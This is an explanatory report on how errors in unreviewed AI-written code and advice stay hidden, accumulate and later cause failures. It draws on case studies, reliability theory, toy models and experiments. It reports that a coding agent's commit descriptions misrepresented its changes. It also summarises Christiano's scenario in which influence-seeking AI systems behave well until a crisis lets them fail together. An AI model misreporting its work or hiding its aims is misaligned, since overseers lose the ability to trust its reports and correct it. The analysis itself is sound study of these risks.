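# Delayed and accumulating harms from unreviewed AI-generated code and advice

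## What unreviewed AI output is and how its harm can be delayed

Unreviewed AI output is AI-generated code or advice that people use before a competent person has checked its content. Many of its errors are obvious immediately because the program will not start or the answer is absurd. Others cause harm only weeks, months or years later, when an unusual condition exposes them. Some are too small to matter individually but together gradually make a piece of software, or a person's judgement, less reliable. Researchers who study delayed harm ask how long such errors stay hidden, whether they accumulate faster than people remove them, and whether the damage comes as a breakdown or a slow decline.

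Two errors in public software illustrate the problem. Both came from Devin, a coding agent. Coding agents are AI systems that edit files, run commands and propose changes with little step-by-step direction. Programmers keep projects like these in a repository, which stores the code and its history. A commit is one recorded change in that history, with an author, a date and a short description. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into the project. If someone other than the author looks at the changes, they usually do so at this point.

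*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that Devin, an AI coding agent, introduced in 2025 into Firecrawl, a popular tool for extracting text from websites. Devin added a line that uses a variable named "cache" inside a method where that variable is undefined. Python looks up a variable only when it runs the line containing it, so the program loads normally and its other functions work, but it crashes whenever somebody runs that line. The commit's description presented the change as a fix for an earlier mistake with the same parameter. The maintainer removed the undefined variable 42 days later.

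The other error is in brave_search_tool.py, part of the tool collection of CrewAI, a framework for building AI agents. In December 2024 Devin added a network request to the file without a timeout, which is a limit on how long a program waits for a reply. The request uses the Python library Requests, which, according to its *Quickstart*, sets no limit unless the programmer does, and a program without one can hang indefinitely. As long as the remote server answers, the code behaves as it would with a timeout. The commit's description mentioned only final formatting changes, and the request was still there when Liu and colleagues examined the project more than a year later. The newer search tools described in CrewAI's *Brave Search Tools* have a default timeout of 30 seconds. CrewAI keeps the older tool available as "legacy", and its documentation doesn't show whether the request has been fixed.

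A developer recounts in *How to Patch Requests to Have a Default Timeout* (2022) that missing timeouts caused several incidents at a client, ev.energy, in code that nobody has attributed to AI. During outages of remote servers, background tasks took 45 minutes instead of 4.5 seconds, which delayed other important work.

### Latent defects, triggers and latency

A latent defect is an error in code or advice that has not yet caused visible harm. A trigger is a condition, such as heavy load, an attack or a rare input, that turns a latent defect into a failure. In the CrewAI file, the trigger is a server that stops responding.

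Engineers had described this mechanism long before AI systems wrote much code. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) breaks it into steps. A fault, here the missing timeout, is dormant until some input or outside condition activates it. It then produces what the paper calls an error, a wrong state inside the running system, which in this case is a process stuck waiting for a reply. If the wrong state reaches the people or programs that rely on the system, the result is a failure. That failure can then act as a fault in the next system, as when the stalled tasks at ev.energy held up other work.

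An error in a system's state does not always cause a failure. The system may never use the incorrect part, may overwrite it, or may switch to a backup. Studies that count latent defects are therefore a poor guide to how many failures will occur.

How long a defect stays dormant depends on the defect and on how people use the system. The undefined variable in firecrawl causes a failure the first time the method is called, while the missing timeout does so only when another company's service has an outage. Avižienis and colleagues add that most of the faults still present in large, complex software are elusive, in that they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests and can be very hard to reproduce. One would expect this if testing and daily use expose the defects with common triggers and leave the rest.

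Sometimes what would trigger the harm does not exist yet when the defect is introduced. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, added a line to a project named hysteria2 that runs a system command through the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The text of the command was fixed, so an outsider could not exploit it. Liu and colleagues point out that if a later edit let untrusted input into that text, an attacker could insert their own commands. Whoever made that edit might not know about the older line. In this case, a developer removed the risky setting before that happened.

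Latency is the time from the introduction of an error to either its harm or its discovery. These can be far apart, so a latency figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one it measures. Firecrawl's 42 days strictly measure neither, since they run to the repair. Liu and colleagues do not report whether any user hit the crash in that time. The maintainer may have removed the undefined variable while fixing something else, because the title of the repair commit refers to an import error, which a bad line inside a method would not cause. The missing timeout has no end date, so its latency is known only to be more than a year.

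### The same pattern in advice

A chatbot might recommend a daily dose of a medicine that is somewhat too high for a patient whose kidneys clear it slowly. The first tablets relieve the symptoms, so the advice seems to have worked, but the drug builds up in the blood for days or weeks. A man who replaced table salt with bromide after consulting a chatbot slowly poisoned himself in a similar way. With legal errors, a specific event more often triggers the harm. A will that lacks a required witness looks valid until its author dies, and a missed filing deadline may come to light only when a court rejects the claim.

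Advice is much harder to study than code. A repository keeps a dated record of each change, so a researcher can find when an error was introduced and when it was removed. A conversation with a chatbot is usually private, and the user may remember only part of it or paraphrase it to others. When the harm appears, perhaps in a hospital, nothing connects it to the advice unless somebody thinks to ask. A later correction to the chatbot also does not reach people who have already acted on the old answer.

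### Three forms of delay

In the simplest form of delayed harm, a single error has no effect until its trigger occurs, and one repair is enough to fix it. The delay depends on how often the trigger occurs, not on the age of the code, so a missing timeout is as dangerous in its first week as in its hundredth.

Many small errors can also add up, even if none of them would cause a serious failure alone. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once wrote code for the web-archiving program ArchiveBox that catches every error raised while a data file loads and silently discards it, so the program keeps running. A maintainer who later finds data missing will lose a little time because there is no error message to explain why. Several hundred such passages would make the whole program hard to diagnose. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts in software that make later changes slower,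 more expensive or riskier.

Harm of this form depends on how fast errors enter compared with how fast people remove them. The developer at ev.energy first tried an audit, adding timeouts wherever they were missing, but new code without them kept getting in, both from the company and from outside packages. *How to Patch Requests to Have a Default Timeout* instead proposes altering the library so that every request has a timeout, even if the programmer forgot to set one.

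Harm can also be delayed when one error repeats and its effect builds each time, as in the overdose. A program with a memory leak fails to release a little memory each time it handles a request, so it runs well for days and stops when no memory is left. The delay depends on the number of repetitions and the margin at the start. Habits can build in the same way. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and a person who skips the check every day may eventually lose the skill to do it.

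Accumulation covers both of these last cases, growth in the number of unresolved errors and growth in the effect of one repeated error. It helps to know which of the two any piece of evidence measures, because many small, separate flaws need steady cleanup, whereas someone has to find a single repeated error.

### What counts as review

Review means that a competent person examines the content before anyone relies on it. Some output gets no review at all, as when an agent's change goes straight into the product or a user simply follows an answer. Approval without reading is hardly better, as when someone merges a pull request or signs a letter without studying it. It also misleads researchers, because it leaves a record that looks the same as one left by a careful reading.

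Automated checks include tests and static analysis. Tests run the code on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Static analysis inspects code, without running it, for patterns linked to bugs, insecurity or poor maintainability. *Closing the agent loop*, an announcement by Devin's maker, Cognition, describes a system in which tests, scanners and linters (simple static-analysis tools) comment on a pull request and Devin repairs what they flag, with no human involved in "mechanical fixes". Such a system can remove only what the tools detect. Code that has passed only automated checks still counts as unreviewed, because no person has asked whether it does the right thing. Answering that takes an expert reader who knows both the subject and how the output will be used.

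Ordinary tests would have caught Devin's two errors only if a programmer had thought to write one that called the faulty method and another that imitated a server that never replies. Static analysis can catch both. Liu and colleagues used it to find flaws of this sort, and Astral's *request-without-timeout (S113)* is a ready-made rule that flags the omission in the CrewAI file. But somebody has to run the tool and act on the result, and the missing timeout lasted more than a year. In Stirling-PDF, a program for editing documents, a maintainer removed a practically harmless unused variable one day after a commit by Claude introduced it, in a change whose title mentions a linting error.

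We don't know whether a person read Devin's two changes before they were added. Liu and colleagues identify AI authorship from labels in the repository's history, such as the agent's name or e-mail address, which don't show whether anyone reviewed the code. In much of the evidence on code, researchers can often establish that an AI system wrote a line, but much less often that nobody checked it. A large volume of AI-written code is an indirect sign that some of it went unreviewed. In a repository where Anthropic had Claude write a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), Claude added nearly 500,000 lines in 3,957 commits within a few weeks. Liu and colleagues think it unlikely that all AI-generated code receives a thorough human review at such a pace. This is reasonable, but they are inferring it from the speed and did not observe whether anyone read the code.

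### Sudden failure and gradual erosion

A sudden failure is a distinct event in which something that seemed to work stops working or does harm. Gradual erosion is a slow decline in reliability, maintainability or human skill without a single identifiable event. Reliability engineers make nearly the same distinction for machines. The glossary of *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, an engineering handbook, uses "sudden" only for failures that nobody anticipated and that had no prior degradation, and contrasts them with failures in which performance gradually declines.

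Only measurements taken before a failure can support a claim of "no prior degradation". For software, these might be the rate of failed requests or the hours that a typical change takes. For a doctor or a programmer, they might be how well the person works when the AI is switched off. If the measurements stay flat until the day of the event, the failure was sudden. If they worsen steadily without an event, the harm is erosion. Without earlier measurements, a collapse at the end of a long decline looks just like a sudden failure.

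The effect of repairs is another clue to the cause. If undoing one change restores the system completely, a single defect was probably to blame, but if no single repair helps much, the trouble lies in the accumulated state of the whole system.

Backups can also make a gradual decline look like a sudden failure. Avižienis and colleagues warn that a system that automatically compensates for its errors can hide a progressive, and eventually fatal, loss of the redundancy that protects it. Users see no problem until the service stops. A careful reviewer at the end of a production line can hide a decline in the same way, catching more errors each month until a busy week when some get through. Someone measuring the reviewer's workload may see gradual erosion where the customer sees a sudden failure.

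Public records are more likely to capture sudden harm than gradual harm. Outage reports are written only after an outage. A CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, is created only after somebody finds and reports a specific flaw, so its date reflects the discovery and may fall years after the flaw entered the code. A project that has become slower and riskier to change, but has had no outage or reported vulnerability, appears in neither record. Avižienis and colleagues define a category that fits such a project better, the dependability failure, which occurs when a system fails more often or more severely than is acceptable. To apply it, someone has to decide what is acceptable and then keep track of the failures.

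### Why recent output looks safer than it is

Most AI-written code is recent, so it has had little time to fail. Liu and colleagues followed the flaws in 302,532 AI-written commits. Almost half of the commits (147,979) were less than three months old when measured, and only 17,612, about 6%, were more than nine months old.

If a latent defect is triggered at random, once a year on average, and nobody repairs it, the chance that it has been triggered after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*). That is 22% after three months, 53% after nine months and 86% after two years. Of a thousand such defects, about 220 would have caused a failure after three months and 860 after two years, so older code shows more failures even when its quality is the same. Comparing the number of failures so far in this year's AI-written code with the number in five-year-old human code therefore makes the AI code look better than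 it is.

The distortion persists when the amount of code keeps growing. If it doubles every six months, then on the same assumptions the share of all defects ever written that have been triggered stays at only about 42% for as long as the doubling continues, because new defects are always being added.

For a related reason, recorded latencies are too short. In code that is three months old, every completed repair took three months or less, and the slower ones are still to come. An average of completed repairs leaves out the CrewAI timeout because it has no repair date.

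Researchers can correct for part of this by comparing code of the same age, or by using methods that record a wait as "at least this long" when the event has not happened yet. Such studies often report a hazard ratio, which compares how likely an event is at any moment in one group with how likely it is in another; a ratio of 1 means no difference. But these corrections work only within the observed period. If a trigger comes once in ten years, two years of data on AI-written code will contain few of the failures it causes.

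## Theories of how hidden errors accumulate and fail

AI-written code is too new for anyone to know how it fares over ten years, so expectations about its long-term effects rest largely on theories about older systems. Software engineers developed some of these theories to explain why programs become harder to change, and accident researchers developed others to explain why plants and ships with elaborate safety devices still fail. The theories differ on whether harm grows with the number of hidden errors or depends mainly on how the parts of a system fit together.

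### Debt, ageing and growing complexity

The comparison of hasty code with debt comes from Ward Cunningham's *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a short report on a program for managers of short-term securities. His team shipped early versions and rewrote them as it came to understand the problem, some sections many times. Cunningham compared shipping first-time code to borrowing. He wrote that a little debt speeds up the work, provided that a rewrite soon repays it. Until then, every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest, and a large enough debt can bring an engineering organisation to a standstill. He observed that immature code may work fine and satisfy the customer completely, but that too much of it still makes a program "unmasterable". Counting bugs can therefore miss the debt, since the code may contain no errors.

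Repaying the debt requires people who know the program. Each member of Cunningham's team knew the whole source code, about four megabytes, at least in general terms. Developers who merge AI-written code without reading it never acquire that knowledge. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls the result "cognitive debt" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Even if the code is easy to understand, the people responsible for it may no longer know what the program is supposed to do or how to change it.

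*Software Aging* (Parnas, 1994) describes two ways a program deteriorates even though its instructions never wear out. Its owners may leave it unchanged while users come to expect more, or people who don't understand the original design may keep changing it, which Parnas calls "ignorant surgery". Each of these uninformed changes adds an exception to the design. The next programmer has to know both the rules and the exceptions, and after many changes nobody understands the program. Later changes then take longer and more often introduce bugs. Observers in the software industry's early years documented systems in which each corrected error introduced, on average, more than one new error, so attempts to lower the failure rate raised it. Parnas had heard of old products with more than 2,000 known, unrepaired bugs.

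It is unclear whether coding agents perform what Parnas calls "ignorant surgery", which is changing a program without understanding its original design idea. An agent can search a large repository faster than a newcomer, but programmers often never wrote that idea down. Parnas considers documentation the most neglected part of software engineering.

Unreviewed code is also much older than AI. Parnas was astonished by how often companies produced commercial programs without adequate review. Small firms had nobody qualified to review code, deadlines left no time for it, and he had known programmers who quit because they resented being reviewed. A fair comparison for unreviewed AI code is therefore the human code that companies actually produce, some of which is also unreviewed.

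Meir Lehman, a computer scientist, reached similar conclusions from the growth of OS/360, an IBM operating system. In *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980), he put maintenance at about 70% of US software spending in 1977. One of his laws is that a program grows more complex as people change it, unless they work to reduce the complexity. He adds in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* that limited resources make this hard to avoid. Effort spent simplifying a program is not available for extending it, so growth slows whether or not the owners choose to simplify it.

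Lehman also explains how a defect can appear in code that nobody has touched. Every program relies on assumptions about its surroundings, and more of them become false as the world changes. Nobody can predict what a program will do when it depends on a false assumption, so a system that has performed well for a long time may suddenly misbehave. No commit introduced such a defect, because the code was correct when it was written. Studies that trace each flaw back to a faulty commit will therefore misdate it or miss it.

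The evidence for Lehman's use of the word "law" is thin. He admits that even the best-documented of the five or so systems he studied gave only about twenty data points, and that intuition strongly influenced his choice of the word. Herraiz's (2013) review of the later literature suggests that doubts about the laws' validity may reflect a crisis in the field, and notes that nobody had revised the laws for more than 15 years.

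### Latent failures and tightly coupled systems

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), the psychologist James Reason examines why disasters happen in systems full of safeguards. He separates active failures, which do harm immediately, from latent human failures, which, like latent defects in software, do no harm until something triggers them. Reason compares latent failures to disease-causing organisms already in the body. The more of them a system contains, the more likely it is that some will meet the conditions that trigger them. One trigger in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger was the unusually low temperature on the night before its launch. Since nobody can foresee every trigger, he argues, safety specialists should spend more of their effort on finding latent failures in advance.

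Reason's figures come from an analysis of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants, received in 1983–84, which identified 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8% of these, and most of the others lay in maintenance or in decisions by managers and organisations. This is good evidence that latent failures are common where something has gone wrong, but showing that plants with more latent failures have more accidents would also require data on plants where nothing happened. Reason concedes that his metaphor is "far from being a workable theory", and that it would be of little use if people could identify latent failures only after an accident.

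He explains more persuasively why organisations let hidden errors build up. Extra production brings quick, clear rewards, whereas safety work has an uncertain short-term return, and news about safety is intermittent and mostly bad. A team that lets a coding agent merge its own changes sees the new features the same week but may not see the first failure for a year.

The sociologist Charles Perrow puts less weight on the number of errors than on the conditions that let small failures combine. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, he starts from the premise that any part of a system can fail and describes two such conditions. The first is complexity, meaning that parts interact in ways their designers did not anticipate, for instance because several depend on the same component. The second is tight coupling, meaning that the process has too little slack for anyone to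 stop one failure from causing the next. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Perrow calls this a system accident, and he considers it "normal" because a complex, tightly coupled system will eventually have one.

If he is right, careful review of every line would not prevent all serious accidents, because parts that are each sound can still interact badly. Extra safeguards can make a system more complex and so create new kinds of accident. At ev.energy, stalled tasks held up other work, which is a small example of coupling.

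Still, Perrow regards system accidents as rare and accidents caused by a single component's failure as far more common. He does not count Challenger, Chernobyl or the chemical leak at Bhopal as system accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. Reason uses the same three disasters as examples of latent failures coming together. This difference fits a warning in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* that the assumptions in an accident model shape what an investigation finds. Perrow adds that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident, but nobody examines the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Case reports on AI-written code have the same weakness.

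### A stock of defects with random triggers

A small model connects accumulation with sudden failure. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a company's software contains a stock of *S* latent defects. Each week programmers and coding agents add *a* new ones, and reviewers remove a fraction *r* of the stock:

next week's stock = *S* + *a* − *rS*

The stock of defects settles at *a*/*r*, where *a* is the number of defects added each week and *r* is the fraction of the stock removed each week. With 9 defects added and 5% of the stock removed each week, it settles at 9/0.05 = 180.

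Now suppose additions double to 18 a week because AI writes more of the code, and reviewers can remove only 10. The stock then grows by 8 a week and reaches 180 + 52 × 8 = 596 after a year.

Suppose also that each defect has an independent 0.1% chance of being triggered in any week. The chance of at least one failure in a week is then 1 − 0.999^*S*, which is about 16% with 180 defects and about 45% with 596.

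In the first three months of growth, the company should expect about 3 failures, compared with 2.3 if the number of hidden errors had stayed at 180. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. In the last three months, it should expect about 7. Customers experience sudden, unrelated failures. Each one stops when somebody repairs a single error, and an engineer who investigates it will correctly conclude that this error caused it. Only someone who tracks the failure rate over many months or counts the hidden errors can see the steady growth.

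The limit on removal matters more than the doubling of additions. If reviewers could keep removing 5% of a growing stock of defects, the stock would level off at 360, but with a fixed limit of 10 removals a week it keeps growing. The table compares these cases with one in which an AI tool also removes defects and another in which repairs introduce new ones.

| Invented case | Defects after a year | Chance of at least one failure in a week |
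|---|---|---|
| 9 added a week, 5% of stock removed | 180 | 16% |
| 18 added, 5% of stock removed | 348 | 29% |
| 18 added, 10 removed | 596 | 45% |
| 18 added, 10 removed by people and 3% of stock by an AI tool | 249 | 22% |
| 18 added, 10 removed, every second repair adds a new defect | 856 | 58% |

### What happens when the assumptions change

Real defects can interact. *How Complex Systems Fail* holds that a catastrophe requires several small failures to combine, since a system's defences stop most single ones. Suppose that a serious failure requires two defects to combine, and that every pair is equally likely to do so. A stock of 180 defects contains 16,110 pairs, and a stock of 596 contains 177,310, so when the stock grows a little over threefold, the rate of serious failures grows elevenfold. Perrow's theory suggests that the rate would stay closer to proportional to the number of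 defects in a program whose parts are well separated, because most pairs could never combine.

Some defects are also easier to trigger than others. Daily use exposes the easy ones first, so 596 defects in an old program would cause fewer failures than the model predicts. This is some reassurance for the owners of a mature program, but less for a team that adds large amounts of new code every week, because that code keeps introducing defects with common triggers.

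In the model, every failure is also equally bad. If only one defect in a hundred can cause a serious outage, a stock of 180 defects causes one about every 11 years, and a stock of 596 about every 3 years. A company with 596 defects could easily go a year without a serious outage and conclude that its review was adequate.

The most questionable assumption may be that review capacity is fixed. Another of Lehman's laws offers some support for it. That law holds that the effective rate of work on a program stays roughly constant over its life, whatever managers decide, but Lehman formulated it when people did all the work. Developers, however, report that they are keeping up. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of respondents said that they always or often verify AI-generated code before using it, and 78.1% named manual code review as a method. The paper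 notes that these answers describe reported practices, not how well those practices prevent debt. A developer who reads twice as much code in the same hours may honestly report verifying it and still catch a smaller share of the errors.

People can also react. One of the practitioners interviewed for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* kept his prompts small to get back small pieces of code, which limits what he adds to what he can read. Managers who notice more outages may slow down releases or hire reviewers. Lehman thought such feedback governs the growth of all large programs. The figure of 596 is based on nobody responding for a year, which is plausible only if the early increase looks like chance, as it does here.

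AI can remove defects as well as add them. If a tool like Cognition's automatic repair loop clears 3% of the stock of defects each week, on top of the 10 that people remove, the stock levels off at about 267 instead of growing without limit. Even a modest percentage can do this because the number of defects the tool removes rises with the stock, while the reviewers' hours do not. But if one defect arrives each week of a kind that neither the tool nor the reviewers can detect, the program will contain 52 of them after a year. Repairs can also introduce defects. If every second repair adds one, ten repairs reduce the total by only five. If repairs add more than one defect each, as in the situation Parnas describes, the best policy may be to stop repairing.

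### Flaws that many systems share

Many programmers now ask the same few AI models for the same common pieces of code, so the same flaw could enter thousands of unrelated programs at different companies. For example, a model that leaves out the timeout on a network request in one project may well leave it out in the next.

Suppose that 100 companies each have one serious flaw with a 0.1% chance of being triggered in any week. If the flaws and triggers are unrelated, at least one company will fail in about one week out of ten, and the chance that all of them fail in the same week is practically zero. If the companies all have the same flaw and one event triggers it everywhere, all 100 fail in one week out of 1,000 on average, and none fail in the other weeks. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. But the shared flaw causes no failures for about 19 years on average, and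 when it does, no company can turn to another for help or a substitute service.

Simultaneous failures at many companies require a common trigger as well as a common flaw. The trigger could be an outage at a large cloud provider, a particular date or a newly published method of attack. If the shared flaw depends on an unusual input at each company, the failures would still be scattered, and the first would be a useful warning to everyone else.

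The year 2000 problem combined a shared flaw with a trigger. Programmers had stored years as two digits, and *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2026) puts the worldwide cost of fixing this at hundreds of billions of dollars. A postscript to a later edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* presents the problem as the "quintessential" normal accident of its time. Unusually, everyone knew the date of the trigger years ahead and could pay for repairs before it came. The trigger for a shared flaw in AI-written code will seldom be so predictable.

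Programs shared flaws long before AI because they relied on the same libraries. But a library has a name and a version number, so its maintainers can correct it once and users can check whether they have the faulty version. When an AI model writes the same flaw separately into a thousand projects, there is no central file to correct, and each copy is worded slightly differently and has a different owner. Reason's distinction between types of failure and their individual instances suggests addressing the whole type. Correcting the model can prevent many instances at once, and a scanning rule for that type can find many. How often an AI model writes the same flaw into separate projects has to be measured, because it cannot be derived from the older theories.

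### A claimed point of no return

In the stock model, a company can always recover. If it hires enough reviewers to remove 20 defects a week while 18 arrive, the stock takes four years to fall from 596 to 180. *The AI Quality Paradox* (Mennillo, 2026), a preprint published in March on the research repository Zenodo, claims instead that a team with too little quality assurance falls into "unrecoverable technical debt".

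Mennillo models a team's capacity to validate code as a number σ. AI-generated code erodes it at the rate γ*v*/σ, where *v* is the velocity of development and γ measures how damaging the code is. QA restores it at the rate η(1 − σ). Together these give

dσ/d*t* = η(1 − σ) − γ*v*/σ

The team's capacity is stable only where erosion and restoration balance, which happens when σ(1 − σ) = γ*v*/η. The left side is at most 1/4, when σ = 1/2. So no balance exists if η is below 4γ*v*, the critical threshold in the preprint's abstract.

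The threshold follows from the form of the equation, not from data. Because Mennillo divides the erosion term by σ, a team loses capacity faster as it weakens. If erosion were proportional to σ instead, the team would always settle at σ = η/(η + γ*v*), and there would be no threshold. An overloaded reviewer may well get worse at an increasing rate, but someone would have to measure that to know which form is closer to the truth.

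Mennillo's equation allows a team to recover even from the "unrecoverable" state if it does enough QA. A team whose capacity has fallen to 0.1 starts to recover if its QA exceeds about 11γ*v*. That is nearly three times the QA that would have kept it stable, so delay makes recovery much harder. *Study: AI-Generated Code Erodes Quality 12x Faster Than Human Code* (AI Productivity, 2026) goes further than the equation when it says that beyond the threshold "no amount of effort pulls you back".

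The data consist of 1,594,764 "file-touch events", or records of changes to files, from 27 datasets in seven programming languages. These records can show how often people rework files, but not whether reviewers were still able to catch errors, so the estimates of γ depend on the equation Mennillo used to obtain them. He puts γ at 0.028 for AI-assisted code and 0.002 for human code and calls the difference about twelvefold, although the printed values give fourteen, which rounding could explain. The abstract also reports that net velocity falls to 0.85 times its former level without QA and rises to 1.32 times that level with one dedicated tester. It presents these figures as results of calibrating the model, whereas AI Productivity reports the first as something that teams "actually saw".

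Mennillo calls his predictions falsifiable and supplies the scripts to reproduce the analysis, but the abstract mentions no team that fell below the threshold and then could not recover. File records could support the narrower claim that people rework AI-assisted code more often. If the equation did hold, a team slightly below the threshold would lose capacity very slowly while σ stayed near one half, and then collapse quickly.

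### From faulty code to society-wide harm

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a similar distinction for society as a whole, between two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, one that wipes out humanity or permanently curtails its potential. On the conventional, "decisive" view, an extremely capable AI system causes it in a single overwhelming event. On the "accumulative" view, smaller harms that people usually class as ethical or social risks build up until they pass a critical threshold.

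*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a slow failure and a fast one. In the slow one, AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can measure, and society gradually loses its ability to steer towards the things it values but cannot measure. In the fast one, AI systems that seek influence behave well while doing so serves them, until a crisis sets off many failures at once and people cannot recover. Neither scenario depends on ordinary coding mistakes, because the systems in the first may do exactly what people trained them to do, and the failures in the second come from the systems' own aims.

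The argument that unreviewed code could cause harm on this scale needs several steps, some better supported than others. Errors can clearly enter a program faster than people remove them, and researchers can check where this happens, as Liu and colleagues did by tracing whether AI-introduced flaws remain in the code. Reason assumes that more defects mean more failures, which is reasonable if triggers are roughly random. Perrow uses actual accidents to argue that local failures can spread through a tightly coupled system, but his main cases are industrial plants, and he mentions software failures only as a possible addition. None of these works shows that banks, hospitals and power companies share enough AI-written code for one trigger to stop them all. The final step is a point beyond which society cannot repair the damage. Kasirzadeh assumes such a point in the accumulative route and Christiano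 assumes one in the fast route, but nobody has measured where it would lie.

Perrow gives a reason to doubt that failures easily become catastrophes. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None became another Bhopal, because the other conditions, such as the wind, a dense population nearby and a lack of warning, did not coincide. Society-wide harm from software may likewise require many things to go wrong together. If so, it would be far rarer than the failures that could start it, and a long period without it would be only weak evidence of safety.

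## Experiments on AI-written code

Researchers can count the flaws in AI-written code in an afternoon. With more time, they can study what happens when somebody has to extend an AI-assisted program, when a coding agent keeps revising its own work, or when a programmer learns a new tool with an AI's help. These experiments do not leave the code in daily use for years, so they provide little evidence of how often its flaws would cause a failure.

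### Flaws at the moment of writing

For *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, then an advanced autocomplete tool, write code for situations where security matters. About 40% of the 1,689 programs contained vulnerabilities, with a higher rate in C (around 50%) than in Python (about 39%), according to *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that a 2023 replication found 27.25% of suggestions insecure, down from 36.54%.

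People may not correct the flaws in code that an AI assistant suggests. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave security-related programming tasks to people with and without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The size of the effect is uncertain, since an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues on writing C found only 10% more security bugs among people who used AI suggestions. But misplaced confidence could keep flaws hidden longer, because people who trust their code may not test it again before an attacker or a scanner finds the flaw.

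All of these experiments used tools that are now years out of date. Veracode, a company that sells software security testing, regularly tests newer models. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) tested 11 new models on 80 programming tasks. The best, GPT-5.5, passed the security test on 68% of them. Six of the 11 passed on only 50–53%, which is below the 56% average for the more than 100 models Veracode has tested over the years. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) put the security pass rate at about 55%, even though more than 95% of the code was syntactically correct.

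Veracode benefits commercially from results like these, and its choice of tasks greatly affects the average. In the previous year's test, Veracode (2025) found vulnerabilities in 45% of cases overall, but the models missed 86% of cross-site scripting threats, in which an attacker gets malicious code to run in another user's browser. The same models would have a lower pass rate on a test with more tasks of that type. These percentages don't apply to AI-written code in general, much of which has little to do with security.

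Even a representative flaw rate would not predict later harm, for the same reasons as any other count of latent defects. The rate also leaves out how many flaws people catch before release. Suppose a company generates 1,000 pieces of code with a model that makes a security error in 44% of them, and its checks catch 95% of the errors, so it releases 22 flaws. A second company also generates 1,000 pieces, using a better model that makes errors in 32%, but its checks catch only 80%, so it releases 64. The flaw rate also counts an error that any scanner would find within an hour the same as one that stays hidden for ten years. Since the test ends before anybody edits the code, it cannot measure technical debt.

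### One round of human maintenance

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for the next developer to change. Some volunteers used AI assistants and others did not as they added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to new volunteers, who had to extend the recipe search again to handle cost, without using AI. One of the two tasks was completed by 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. Of the 75 who completed the second task, 40 worked on AI-assisted code and 35 on code written without AI.

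| Result of the second task | Code first written with AI | Code first written without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Mean CodeHealth (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Mean self-rated productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

CodeHealth is a score from CodeScene, the company where Borg works. It is lower when a file contains patterns known to make code hard to understand. Test coverage is the share of lines that the tests run. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect. None of these differences is statistically significant.

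This does not establish that AI-assisted code is as easy to maintain as other code. Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They had 75, which gave them about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Their confidence interval for the difference in median time ranges from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. A 38-minute delay on a 173-minute task would be a 22% slowdown, which is large enough to matter to a software company's budget.

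A smaller effect could also matter if it compounded. If each change to a program made the next one take 5% longer, changes would take twice as long after about 14 of them. An experiment of this size that tested only one change would probably not detect a 5% slowdown.

The two groups' code also changed in different ways, despite the similar averages. People who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex method worse in 55% of solutions, compared with 31% in the other group, and more often added long compound conditions (18% against 3%). But they also removed more complex methods (20% against 9%). The other group more often introduced a different weakness, passing many plain numbers and strings between methods. A longer experiment could show whether the added complexity outweighs the extra clean-up.

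The experiment is also weak evidence about unreviewed code. Every solution from the first phase had passed the acceptance tests, and many of the developers supervised the AI closely. One with 30 years of experience had to keep reminding the assistant to follow current practice. Borg and colleagues collected the data between October 2024 and January 2025, before coding agents were common, and saw nobody hand the whole task to an agent. Two thirds of the people assigned to the second task never submitted a valid solution. If any of them gave up because the program they were given was too tangled, the results would not include that program. The null finding is therefore compatible with the rises in complexity that other researchers have measured across whole projects after developers adopted AI.

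### Programs that agents extend themselves

No person reads the code between changes in the experiments by Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*. Their benchmark contains 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new requirement and the code it wrote earlier, but it has no memory of the previous conversation and cannot see the tests. In one problem it builds a tool for searching source code:

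1. The tool searches Python files for exact text or simple text patterns and prints the location of each match.
2. It must also search JavaScript and C++ files.
3. Users can search for a code structure, such as a certain kind of function call, whatever names the code uses.
4. Users can combine search rules and have the tool correct the matches automatically.
5. The tool must also handle Go, Rust and Java.

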